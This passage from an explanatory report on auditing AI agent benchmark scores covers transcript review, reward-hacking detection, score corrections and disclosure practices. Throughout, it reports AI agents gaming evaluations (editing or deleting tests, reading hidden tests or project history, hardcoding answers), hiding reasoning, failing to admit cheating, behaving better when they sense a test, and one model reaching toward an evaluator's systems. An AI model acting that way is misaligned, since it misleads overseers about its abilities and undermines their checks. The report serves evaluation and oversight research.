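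Changes to the harness can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records a major upgrade to the scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, which improved scores significantly. Epoch re-tested important models, and its main chart now leaves out results from before the upgrade.

When scores are near 100%, a few grading errors can matter more than the difference between two models. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Opus 5 failed four tasks and GPT-6 Astra failed 20, a gap too large for chance alone to explain. But if 23% of the benchmark's tasks accept wrong patches, about 148 tasks are affected. Opus 5's lead would disappear if it had passed 16 more of those tasks (about one in nine) with wrong patches than Astra did. There is no evidence that it did, but we can't rule it out from the scores alone.

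The 51-task Hard subset separates some systems better. Astra passed 46 of those tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 30, although Dan and colleagues describe the two as tied on the rest of the benchmark. Dan and colleagues chose tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, then had experts review them to remove faulty ones. The subset still can't reliably rank the top four systems. Ranking them would require harder tasks than the public benchmark now contains.

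## Auditing transcripts, and how far to trust an audit

Transcripts often show how an agent passed its tasks, which a pass rate can't. A tester who has kept them can check whether the agent downloaded a fix, edited a test or wrote code that works only on the test inputs, and can then correct the score. But the people and models that review transcripts make mistakes. When cheating is rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of honest runs can double its apparent rate.

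### The steps of an audit

A careful audit has five steps:

1. Define the prohibited conduct for this benchmark, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
2. Hide the pass or fail result from the reviewer.
3. Have a model screen every transcript and flag anything suspicious.
4. Check the flagged transcripts by hand, along with a random sample of the unflagged ones.
5. Rescore the benchmark.

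The definition of cheating has to fit the benchmark because an action can be legitimate in one test and cheating in another. CVE-Bench, for example, asks agents to attack a server through a known software vulnerability. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the centre's old instructions banned looking up any additional information about the vulnerability. Taken literally, this ruled out downloading the program's source code, which a human researcher would normally do. The instructions also didn't say that the agent had to use that vulnerability. CAISI rewrote the rules on both points and found that clearer rules also reduced false alarms from its reviewing models.

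Evaluators differ on whether reviewers should see an attempt's result. Cursor hid the result from its auditing agent, but CAISI shows it to its reviewing models because they had struggled to work out whether an attempt had succeeded. A reviewer who knows an attempt passed may look harder for a reason to disqualify it, or may accept an odd solution because it worked. Hiding the result has little downside, since a program can match the reviewers' findings with the results afterwards. Reviewers do need to know the intended solution, because without it CAISI's models often mistook ordinary solutions to hacking challenges for shortcuts.

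CAISI recommends starting the screening with overzealous reviewers, for instance by asking them to flag every internet search. People can discard false alarms later, but they will probably never read a transcript that wasn't flagged. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with AISI and other evaluators on how to build and check such screening tools. AISI has released a free one, Inspect Scout.

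The auditor can rescore the existing runs, as METR did, or repair the tasks and run them again. Repaired tasks need a new audit. Luo and colleagues blocked access to the project history in one SWE-Bench Pro task, which stopped the recorded exploit. But in one of seven new attempts, the agent read a copy of the hidden test left elsewhere in the environment.

An audit can also show that a score is too low. AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models on hacking tasks and found that one model had done almost nothing but refuse in about 30% of its attempts. It entered most of these refusals in the answer-submission tool, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The refusals counted as failures in the pass rate, though they didn't show whether the model could have solved those tasks.

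### What CAISI found in its own records

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three different models read each transcript, using a list of known kinds of cheating for that benchmark. Each model reports what it found, with a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counts a finding if the average confidence is at least 5, so scores of 8, 6 and 2 would be enough.

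| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of attempts that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code only for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server without using the vulnerability | 4.8% |

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call these figures lower bounds. People confirmed every success in the table, but the reviewing models may have missed others.

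Cheating varied between models, which the averages don't show. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had five models attempt 498 tasks once each. Both cases of reading newer code came from OpenAI's o3, and all five cases of satisfying the tests without fixing the bug came from o4-mini. Cheating therefore added one percentage point to o4-mini's score and, as far as CAISI could tell, nothing to the scores of three of the other models.

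The CVE-Bench rate probably reflects the tasks more than the models, because there were only 15 tasks and several models found loopholes in the same few. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap the server in an endless loop, but it sent random data until the server stopped responding.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model guessed an answer on Cybench at least once, and some guessed in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On eight SWE-bench tasks, o4-mini edited the test files, which had no effect because the grader restores them. An audit should count such attempts separately from unearned passes.

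These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the low rates may not apply to newer ones. Cursor's audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved most of its successful fixes on a similar benchmark.

### Held-out tests, file edits and model judges

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting reward hacking. Agents received 154 hard programming-contest problems, along with most of the test cases and the program that runs them, which let them copy the expected answers into their code or edit the tests. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, usually because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers.

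The first method was to hold back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and run them after the agent had finished. Code that only contains the visible answers should fail these. Across three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, but only seven were reward hacking. Three used a rough rule that works for many inputs but not all, three were correct but too slow, and one missed an unusual case. Three other submissions that used a rough rule passed every test.

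A larger study also suggests that failing hidden tests is weak evidence of cheating. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. On the tasks that allowed a comparison, the agents' work scored an average of 18 points higher on the test cases they had been given than on hidden ones. Yet agents tried to cheat in only 1.3% of all attempts.

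The second method, detecting edits to the test files, produced six alerts, all for Google's Gemini CLI, but none exposed an undeserved pass. In five cases, the agent had deleted the test program after its solution passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had changed the test program, which Gabor and colleagues count as reward hacking, but its solution was correct.

Model judges, which read only the problem and the agent's final code, were best at detecting reward hacking. People confirmed 12 cases of reward hacking among 308 submissions from Claude Code and Codex. As a judge, GPT-5 missed two of these, both on ambiguous problems, and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other submissions.

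Twelve cases are too few to measure a judge's accuracy well. The Wilson interval for the share that GPT-5 caught runs from 55% to 95%. Gabor and colleagues hand-checked only a few of the submissions that no method had flagged, so all three methods may have missed some reward hacking. Short contest programs are probably easier to judge than long coding tasks. Gabor and colleagues note that the ImpossibleBench team found judges substantially less accurate on SWE-bench than on contest problems, and that METR had a false-alarm rate of 4.6% on more complex tasks.

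### Correcting for a reviewer's mistakes

Two numbers describe a reviewer's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of unearned passes that the reviewer flags. Specificity is the share of earned passes that the reviewer correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged passes are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

**flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

Solving for the true rate gives

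**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 85% flags 12% of passes. If its specificity is 97%, the true rate is 0.09/0.82, or about 11%. If its specificity is 92%, the true rate is 0.04/0.77, or about 5%. For 1,000 passes, the numbers are as follows:

| | Specificity 97% | Specificity 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Unearned passes | 110 | 52 |
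| Unearned passes flagged | 93 | 44 |
| Earned passes flagged by mistake | 27 | 76 |
| All flagged passes | 120 | 120 |

In the second case, most flags are false alarms, because there are so many more earned passes to misjudge. If the reported score is 80%, counting every flagged pass as a failure would lower it by 9.6 points. Counting only the truly unearned passes as failures would lower it by 8.8 points in the first case and 4.2 in the second.

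In EvilGenie, GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of Claude Code's submissions as reward hacking. With the error rates that Gabor and colleagues measured, the formula gives 4.3%, and people confirmed 3.9%. This isn't an independent check of the formula, because the error rates come partly from the same submissions. With METR's false-alarm rate of 4.6%, the same 4.5% would be consistent with no reward hacking. Auditors should therefore not use error rates measured on one benchmark to correct an audit of another.

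Checking every flagged transcript by hand removes the false alarms, if the reviewers make no mistakes. In the second case above, this would leave 44 confirmed cases, or 4.4%. The auditor still needs to know how many cases the model missed, which is why the fourth step includes unflagged transcripts. If someone reads 200 of the 880 unflagged transcripts and finds no cases, the Wilson interval runs up to 1.9%, which would be about 17 missed cases among the 880. The true rate is then probably between 4.4% and 6.1%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

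### Unearned passes without proof of cheating

An audit that counts only proven cheating can miss many unearned passes. Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing transcripts from five benchmarks and sorted them into legitimate passes, violations (which require evidence of a deliberate exploit that affected the grade) and other unearned passes.

In one violation, a Terminal-Bench agent had to compute a code from an image and knew the first six characters of the correct code. It invented a constant that happened to produce those characters. In another task, an agent had to look up a list but received only the introduction to a web page. It then claimed that the page ranked an item seventeenth. Luo and colleagues counted its pass as unearned but not as a violation, because nothing showed that the false claim had earned the credit.

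In their method, a program searches each transcript for warning signs, such as commands that read the project's history, and a model then gives a verdict. A second model challenges that verdict, looking for a violation if the first model accepted the pass and testing the evidence if the first rejected it. If the two disagree, a third model decides. This step changed the verdict in 7.9% of the cases.

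The results for SWE-Bench Pro show why the two kinds of unearned pass need separate figures.

| Model | Violations | Other unearned passes | All unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1.9% | 27.9% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.3% | 1.9% | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.5% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.5% | 0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.1% | 0% | 11.1% |

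GPT-5.1 Codex looks almost as clean as Astra when judged only by violations, but nearly a third of its passes were unearned. Most violations on this benchmark came from access to published solutions, which a stricter harness can block, but many of the other unearned passes call for better grading.

The sharp falls for Astra and Fable 5.1 don't prove that the newer models are more honest. The runs came from existing records with different rules on network access and project history, and Luo and colleagues say that a change in those settings could have contributed. The table's results also can't be applied to the whole benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 104 tasks in their sample, but Sol scored 51.4% on the full benchmark in the runs that Yao and colleagues examined, so the sampled tasks must be unusually easy to pass, whether honestly or by cheating.

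Human checking was also limited, covering only 39 transcripts, which two of the researchers labelled independently. They agreed in 34 cases on whether the pass was earned, and in 31 on the exact label. One was consistently harsher than the other. The models' verdicts matched all 31 agreed labels. This is encouraging, but it leaves out the eight hardest cases, where the researchers chose different labels, and a perfect result on 31 is compatible with an error rate of up to 11%.

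### Why audits should count actions

Asking an agent whether it cheated, or looking for a confession in its reasoning, might save an auditor work. AISI tested both methods in a July 2026 study of hacking tasks with written rules. It used a model to monitor the agents' reasoning and actions. The study covered 475 runs for each of five leading models, and all five tried to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

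When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that even when the models acknowledged a prohibited action, they often presented it as permitted. Their written reasoning was no more reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 decides when to write out its reasoning, and it wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases.

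*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found reasoning much more revealing. In 97% of 467 cheating episodes, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the tests conflicted with the specification it had been given. Such a direct conflict is hard to overlook, which may explain part of the difference from AISI's result. But the agents disclosed the problem to the user, even partly, in only 55% of the episodes. For GPT-5.6 and Gemini, the researchers had only the provider's summary of the reasoning, so an outside auditor may see less than the developer can.

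Requesting a report is still worthwhile. *Truthgate* (2026) gave Claude models impossible coding tasks and found that a final report, when requested, was highly informative about cheating. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. A confession is therefore useful evidence of cheating, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a model didn't cheat.

In OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues count an attempt to cheat only if the agent carried it out and the commands themselves show its purpose. Examples include altering the program that collects the agent's work, or trying one random seed after another to reconstruct the hidden answers. They accept stated reasoning as supporting evidence but never require it, because models reveal very different amounts of it. If they did require it, Opus 4.7 could look more honest than a model that cheats just as often but writes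 out its reasoning.

The rules Luo and colleagues use are more exposed to this problem, since most violations under those rules require evidence of intent. A model that hides its reasoning could have fewer violations and more "other" unearned passes than an equally dishonest model that shows its reasoning. The total number of unearned passes is less affected, so it is safer for comparing models.

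Models screened all 2,912 OWE-Bench attempts, and people checked every finding that counted. They found cheating in 38 attempts, eight of which had scored above zero. Cole and colleagues set those eight scores to zero, which lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points and did not change the rankings. They also list 11 borderline cases they did not count, so readers can apply a stricter rule.

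The ranking of models by attempts to cheat is less stable. Ten of the 38 cases come from a task in which agents had to write a program that turns unfamiliar drawings into 3D models. Their programs returned stored copies of public examples, which Cole and colleagues consider the least clear-cut kind of cheating. Gemini 4 Argon has the most attempts, 11, when these cases are counted, but excluding them leaves it with eight, behind a model called Beam 1.0 with nine.

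Counting actions can miss improper passes that leave no telltale command, such as when an agent writes out a memorised solution. National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”* reports AISI's statement that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating affected its published results. An evaluator can hardly say more than that, since its evidence wouldn't include any cheating that its monitoring missed.

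### Evaluation awareness

An audit of a coding score needs to establish only what happened during the test. For safety results, readers also want to know how often the model will deceive its users or break its rules in ordinary use. That rate can differ from the one a developer reports from tests if the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

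It is less of a problem for most measures of ability if a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that recognises a coding test still has to write a working program, although it could do badly on purpose. In a safety test, it can often get a good result by behaving well only during the test.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary tasks but only 1% of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of an evaluator's tasks, the measured rate will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. An auditor could read every transcript correctly and still underestimate the rate in ordinary use by a factor of more than three. Running more tests would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

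Results differ on how much agents change their behavior when they might be watched. In the *Truthgate* experiments, one sentence announcing a reviewer removed most cheating, with no measurable loss of honest work. But a sentence that only stated the expected standard had a similar effect, so fear of detection may not be the reason, and the paper doesn't settle what is. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, mentioning an auditor changed some agents' thoughts more than their actions. For example, DeepSeek considered being caught in 53% of its cheating episodes, up from 18%.

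Even when a model doesn't recognize that it is being tested, instructions not to cheat can make it look more honest than it is. *CheatBench* (2026) warns that tests with such instructions may understate cheating in ordinary use, where people often don't say that they expect honest work.

A transcript can reveal that a model is aware of being tested when the model mentions the test in its reasoning, as METR noticed with GPT-5.6 Sol. The lack of any mention is weaker evidence that the model was unaware, because so much reasoning is missing or summarised. Awareness may also become harder to check. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let one AI system monitor another are weakening.

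Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an AISI report on tests of whether models secretly act against their developers' wishes. The report criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. A simple control is to run the same task with and without signs that it is a test. If the model behaves the same in both versions, its results are more likely to hold outside testing, though it may have recognised both as tests.

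Bad conduct in a test is usually more informative than good conduct. In one of AISI's evaluations, a faulty set-up made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service and used it to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. That transcript is strong evidence that the model will sometimes go far outside its task. If the model had given up, the evaluators would have learned much less about what it would do in a company's network.

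## What developers and benchmark authors should disclose

An auditor can check a score against its transcripts only if the tester has kept them and will share them. Other checks depend on facts that only one party has. A developer knows what it trained its model on and how many versions it tried. The benchmark's authors know how they wrote the tasks and which ones have turned out to be faulty. The tester knows the settings, the network rules and how each attempt ended.

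| What to disclose | Inflation it would expose | Check it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, effort setting, scaffold, time and token limits | A score from a system that customers can't buy | Run the same system again |
| Every version tested on the benchmark, including withheld results | Luck from choosing the best of several versions or runs | Estimate the expected excess and ask for a fresh run |
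| Training cut-off, decontamination method and number of test items found | Memorised answers | Compare scores on older and newer items, or on matched and unmatched ones |
| Use of the benchmark or look-alike tasks in training | Benchmark-specific optimisation | Test the model on new questions in a different format |
| Network access and the files the agent could read | Answer retrieval | Repeat the test with those routes closed |
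| The grader's code, or the judge model and its instructions | Grader exploitation | Submit empty and deliberately wrong answers |
| Known faulty tasks | Passes on tasks with lenient or unfair tests | Recalculate the score without them |
| Rules on cheating, with the score before and after applying them | Unearned passes counted as successes | Apply a stricter or looser rule |
| Transcripts | Shortcuts taken during the test | Audit the passes independently |
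| Number of tasks, attempts and crashes, with a margin of error | A lead that is only chance | Recalculate the interval and compare systems |

### Details that make a disclosure useful

A true disclosure can still be too vague to use. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems. The score comes from the website Artificial Analysis and covers MATH-500, a smaller selection of those problems. Model names can also be too vague. One source may write "gpt-4" where another gives the dated version, "gpt-4-0613".

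A training cut-off is most useful when the benchmark's tasks are dated. Suppose a model passes 240 of 300 tasks from before its cut-off (80%) and 124 of 200 later ones (62%). The 18-point gap is well outside its margin of error of about 8 points. The later tasks may be harder, so the reader should also look at a model whose cut-off is later than all the tasks. If that model shows the same gap, difficulty is the likelier explanation. The developer needs to disclose cut-off dates for both its pre-training and post-training data.

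A claim to have "decontaminated" the data means little without the method, because developers' rules for flagging a test item have ranged from a shared run of eight tokens to a 70% overlap with the training data. Many developers treat their training data as a trade secret, but they can still publish the matching rule, the number of test items it flagged and the model's score on the remaining items without revealing the data.

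A benchmark score depends on the total number of tasks as well as the number passed. Wang and colleagues, who built BenchJack, recommend that testers not silently leave out tasks that failed to run. If an agent passes 368 of 500 tasks and 40 others crash, its score is 73.6% with the crashed tasks included and 80% without them.

Disclosures of known defects should include a date, because a sound benchmark can break later. OSWorld's tests of the Chrome browser use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks, which lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Two agents tested a year apart on the same benchmark may therefore have been given different tests.

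Testers often adjust their prompts or grading after seeing early results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. These records matter because a tester who tries eight prompts on the full benchmark and reports the best one benefits from luck, just as a developer does by reporting the best of eight model versions. The guidance also recommends comparing an automatic grader's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. Readers need the result of that comparison, not just an assurance that it took place.

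### One score, two statements

Here are two invented statements about the same result. The first resembles many launch announcements:

> Lark 3 sets a new state of the art on RepairBench with 80%, showing exceptional ability in real-world software engineering.

The second gives a reader enough to judge it:

> Lark 3 (version of 4 May, high effort) passed 400 of the 500 tasks in RepairBench 2.1, or 80.0% (95% interval 76% to 83%), with one attempt per task. We ran the test ourselves with the benchmark's standard scaffold and grader, a one-hour limit, and no access to the network or project history. We counted three crashed attempts as failures. We tested six versions of the model and chose the one with the highest score. That version scored 78.6% in a second run. Our training data, including post-training data, ends in January. We searched it for eight-token sequences that also appear in the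 benchmark and found matches for 20 tasks, of which the model passed 18. We also trained the model on 30,000 bug-fixing tasks in the same format. RepairBench lists 12 of its tasks as faulty, and the model passed five of them. Our rules forbid code written only to pass the tests. A model screened every passing attempt for violations, and people confirmed nine. Counting those as failures lowers the score to 78.2%. Transcripts for 50 randomly chosen tasks are public.

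The second statement lets readers make several corrections. The model passed 382 (79.6%) of the 480 tasks for which the search found no match, so the overlap it did find probably made little difference. Leaving out the 12 faulty tasks raises the score slightly, to 80.9%. The second run is a better guide than the first because the developer didn't select it. If it contained the same share of violations as the first, its corrected score would be about 77%.

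The 30,000 look-alike tasks are harder to allow for, because no calculation from these figures can remove their effect. But knowing about them gives a buyer a reason to try the model on bug reports in a different format, which the first statement alone would not.

The longer version takes some work to write, though a careful tester already has almost all the facts in it. That work becomes an obstacle when every organisation uses a different form. Reuel and colleagues argue that earlier checklists have seen little use partly because evaluators had to copy the same information into several documents.

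### Five reporting schemes

Several groups have proposed standard lists, for different people to fill in. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) offers model developers a short summary sheet. Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards, a separate project despite the similar name, use software to collect information from published sources. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmark authors, which has 13 items on reporting as well as items on task and grader design. Wang and colleagues turned the faults behind BenchJack's exploits into 30 yes-or-no questions. CAISI searched its own records for cheating and published recommended practices based on that search.

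| Scheme | Main contents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | Languages and types of input tested; benchmark, metric, score and prompting for each ability; safety results; outside risk assessments | Contamination, margins of error, network access, transcripts |
| Evaluation Cards | Settings needed to repeat a test; completeness of documentation; who reported the score; disagreements between reports | Random seeds and hardware; chance variation in its comparisons; pilot runs |
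| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Open data and code; protection against contamination; known flaws and their effect on scores; statistical significance; baselines | What a given developer trained on and how many versions it tried |
| BenchJack's checklist | Separation of agent and grader; safe handling of answers; permissions; attacks to try before release | Training data, margins of error, publication of the answers |
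| CAISI's practices | Transcripts or a sample of them; settings; review method; standard rules for each benchmark | Training data, margins of error, versions tested |

The gaps partly reflect each scheme's purpose. BenchJack's checklist is for designing a secure benchmark, so it understandably doesn't cover statistics. Benchmark authors could easily make the checklist more useful to readers by publishing their answers, including the score an agent gets for returning nothing, which should be zero.

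None of the five requires a developer to list the versions it tried and the results it withheld. This is a serious omission because, without that list, readers can't allow for luck in which results were selected. Preregistration would help. Before the test, the tester publishes a plan that states the version, the number of runs and the scoring rules, so readers can see any later change. Reuel and colleagues' tool has a field for a link to such a plan, but the field is empty for all 635 benchmarks in their collection.

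Transcripts are probably the most useful item in these schemes for outsiders, who can use them to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the test took place. The SWE-bench repository hosts transcripts of systems on its leaderboard. After someone discovered that agents could read later fixes in the project history, other people checked those transcripts to see which results were affected. CAISI also learned from published transcripts that other evaluators ran SWE-bench Verified offline, while its own agents had internet access. The benchmark's documentation had no clear rule on internet access. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and in its cybersecurity tests it lets agents install packages and visit approved sites.

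Other official guidance is still being developed. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers both language models and agents and includes a part on reporting results. The draft was open for comment until the end of March. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a voluntary standard drafted for NIST in July, covers datasets and models but excludes whole systems, because NIST considers documentation practices for those less mature. This considerably limits its use for agent scores, which also depend on the scaffold. The international network's guidance likewise leaves most of the problems specific to agent tests to other documents.

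### What developers publish now

Reuel and colleagues made the largest measurement, applying their tool to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They looked for the minimal settings another tester would need: the temperature, the limit on output length and, for agents, the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. No agentic result included the evaluation plan or the run limits.

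Developers documented their test settings less fully than outside testers did. Across the 180 model-benchmark pairs for which the collection had results from both, the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

These figures cover what the tool could find in its sources, which may not be everything that developers published. It collects results through converters for common testing software, copies of leaderboards and contributions from volunteers, so it could easily miss a temperature setting reported in the appendix of a technical report. The tool's measure of how well benchmarks are documented has the same problem. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the expected information, or about three fields out of 28, but the tool had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median therefore partly reflects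 the tool's coverage, and a benchmark's original paper may contain much more. Still, a buyer who relies on leaderboards would face the same gaps.

Outside confirmation is rare, as only 1.8% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from more than one party. Within the collection, 181 groups of results allowed a comparison between organisations, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold, which shows why the missing settings matter. The threshold isn't adjusted for the size of the benchmark or variation between runs, and people may be more likely to publish a second result when it conflicts with the first, so the 52% figure doesn't mean that half of all published scores are wrong.

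Benchmark authors also leave out important information. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found no acknowledgment of design or implementation weaknesses in eight of them. None met all the reporting criteria, though the researchers describe BIRD, a test of database queries, as a good example of reporting.

Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in their own form for three models from public documents. One was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google announced in December 2024:

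- **Inputs and outputs.** Google stated these clearly. The model accepted text, images, video and audio, and produced text.
- **Languages.** The documentation listed languages that Google had trained the model to use, but not the ones it had tested.
- **Scores.** Google gave results for 13 benchmarks, but a reader had to consult both a blog post and the developer documentation to get an overview.
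- **Metrics and prompting.** Dhar and colleagues could not establish either for any of the 13 scores.
- **Safety.** Google described a review by an internal committee but gave no concrete findings or benchmarks.
- **Outside assessment.** The form has no entry for one.
- **Disputing a result.** Users could write to a general developer forum.

The form has no place for most of the items that would reveal an inflated score, such as contamination or the number of versions tested, so we can't tell from this case whether Google disclosed them. The form also needs a way to record that something is unknown. When Dhar and colleagues didn't know how Google had prompted the model, they entered the score under "alternative prompting", which a reader could take to mean that Google had given the model worked examples.

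Reporting only an average can hide as much as leaving a field blank. OLMo 2, another of the three models, had a single safety score of 80.6, averaged over six datasets. It could have scored about 81 on each of them, or about 97 on five and close to zero on the sixth.

More recent releases also have gaps. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card omits the number of items in one internal benchmark. A score of 80% would have a margin of error of 11 points with 50 items and 2.5 points with 1,000.

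The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, a paper on the Evaluation Cards tool, sensibly treats a missing field as a claim that nobody has made. A developer that doesn't mention network access hasn't claimed to have blocked it, so a cautious buyer should treat the score as if the agent had open access, though the omission isn't evidence that the agent looked up any answers.

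### Openness and test secrecy

The strongest objection to full disclosure is that developers can train on public tasks, deliberately or not, which can ruin the test. But outsiders can't check secret tasks for faults. OpenAI needed access to SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks to estimate that 30% of them were broken.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default, with exceptions for test sets, dangerous material and methods of attacking models. It proposes that benchmark authors keep some of their data private and use the score on that data as a control. How much to keep private is an open question, but ISED thinks it has to be a large proportion, because otherwise a developer could use the public tasks as patterns for generating training data.

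A large private part also makes it easier to detect a gap between public and private scores. Suppose a model passes 80% of the public tasks and 72% of equally difficult private ones. If a 500-task benchmark has 250 of each, the margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 points, so the eight-point gap is just large enough to detect. If only 50 of the 500 tasks are private, the margin is 13 points and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

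A public sample can give readers some idea of a private benchmark's quality. If reviewers find faults in 15 of 50 randomly chosen tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark runs from 19% to 44%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the benchmark has serious problems. The sample has to be random, since authors could otherwise publish only their best tasks. Authors can also release the full benchmark when they retire it, so that outsiders can check the old scores, though this comes too late for anyone who has already bought a product because of them.

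Transcripts raise the same difficulty, because a successful one usually contains the answer. Those from cybersecurity or biology tests may also contain dangerous instructions, and a company may want to protect the prompts in its scaffold. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. If that is impossible, the tester can publish the settings and explain how it reviewed the transcripts. Reference solutions also reveal answers, but reviewers need them to recognise shortcuts. CAISI therefore recommends providing them in a format that software can read, though it suggests that authors might share the files only on request.

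ISED distinguishes three audiences for dangerous material. The public can get a description of how the evaluators built and checked the dataset, perhaps with artificial examples. Trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. This arrangement is reasonable, but the public has to trust the bodies that have access, so those bodies should publish what they checked and any interest they have in the result.

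An auditor with access can read a random sample instead of everything. If 5% of a system's passes are unearned, a sample of 60 passes has about a 95% chance of including at least one unearned pass. The auditor has to choose the sample, and the developer must not be able to change the files afterwards.

A cryptographic commitment can meet the second condition. The developer runs each transcript through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter in the file changes the string, and there is no practical way to make a different file with the same string. The developer publishes the strings along with the score. When an auditor later asks for 60 transcripts, anyone with access to them can recompute the strings and confirm that the files haven't changed. Benchmark authors can use the same method to show that they haven't changed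 a private test since a certain date.

Short files need extra protection. An answer key for ten four-option questions has only about a million possible versions, so a computer could hash them all and find the one that matches. Adding a long random string to the key before hashing prevents this.

A commitment shows only that a file existed in that form when the developer published the string. A developer could run a test five times, commit to all five sets of transcripts and later mention only the best. The other four runs are harder to hide if every commitment goes into a public register before the developer knows the score.

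Keeping a file secret doesn't necessarily protect it from an agent. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, stored its tests in a password-protected archive. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent without the password could still list the files and replace the tests with ones that always pass.

### What an outsider can verify

Most disclosures come from the party with an interest in the score, so it helps to know which ones outsiders can confirm. Facts about a public benchmark are the easiest to confirm because anyone can run the grader on an empty answer, inspect the tasks that the authors list as faulty or recalculate a margin of error. An outsider can also repeat the test if the model version, scaffold and settings are all available. The result won't match exactly, but a difference well beyond the normal variation between runs would cast doubt on the published score.

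An auditor needs a run's transcripts to check claims about what happened during it. Commitments and random samples are useful because a tester could edit transcripts or leave out awkward ones. The auditor also needs the tester's rules and a list of disputed cases, like the one the OWE-Bench team published.

An outsider can sometimes disprove a developer's claim about training data but can't confirm it. If a model recites a benchmark's questions word for word, the developer's statement that it removed them from the training data is clearly wrong or incomplete. But if the model recites nothing, the questions may still have been in the data. Testing the model on new questions has the same limit when a developer says it avoided training on data that resembles the benchmark. Someone independent would have to search the training data to confirm either claim.

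The number of versions tested is the hardest item to check. When a developer runs a public benchmark on its own computers, outsiders can't see how many versions it tested. Chatbot Arena's operators, by contrast, know how many private models each company has entered, because every entry goes through their site. A benchmark with a private test set could similarly grade all submissions itself and publish how many each developer made.

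## Independent evaluation, private test sets and legal duties

Readers who don't want to rely on a developer's own account can look for results from outside testers, who can rerun a public benchmark, write a new test and keep it secret, or work inside the company with access to its models and records. Some laws also require developers to document their tests or say whether outsiders took part, but these requirements mostly concern severe risks.

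### What a rerun adds

Rerunning a benchmark is a good way to check whether a developer reported its result accurately. CAIS compared its own SWE-Bench Pro scores with the published ones for five models, using OpenAI's scaffold for the three OpenAI models. Each CAIS score was within four points of the published one. For Claude Opus 4.5, CAIS got 51.4% and Anthropic had reported 51.6%. With 731 tasks and scores near 50%, two separate runs can differ by about five points by chance, so these differences don't suggest that either company misreported its scores.

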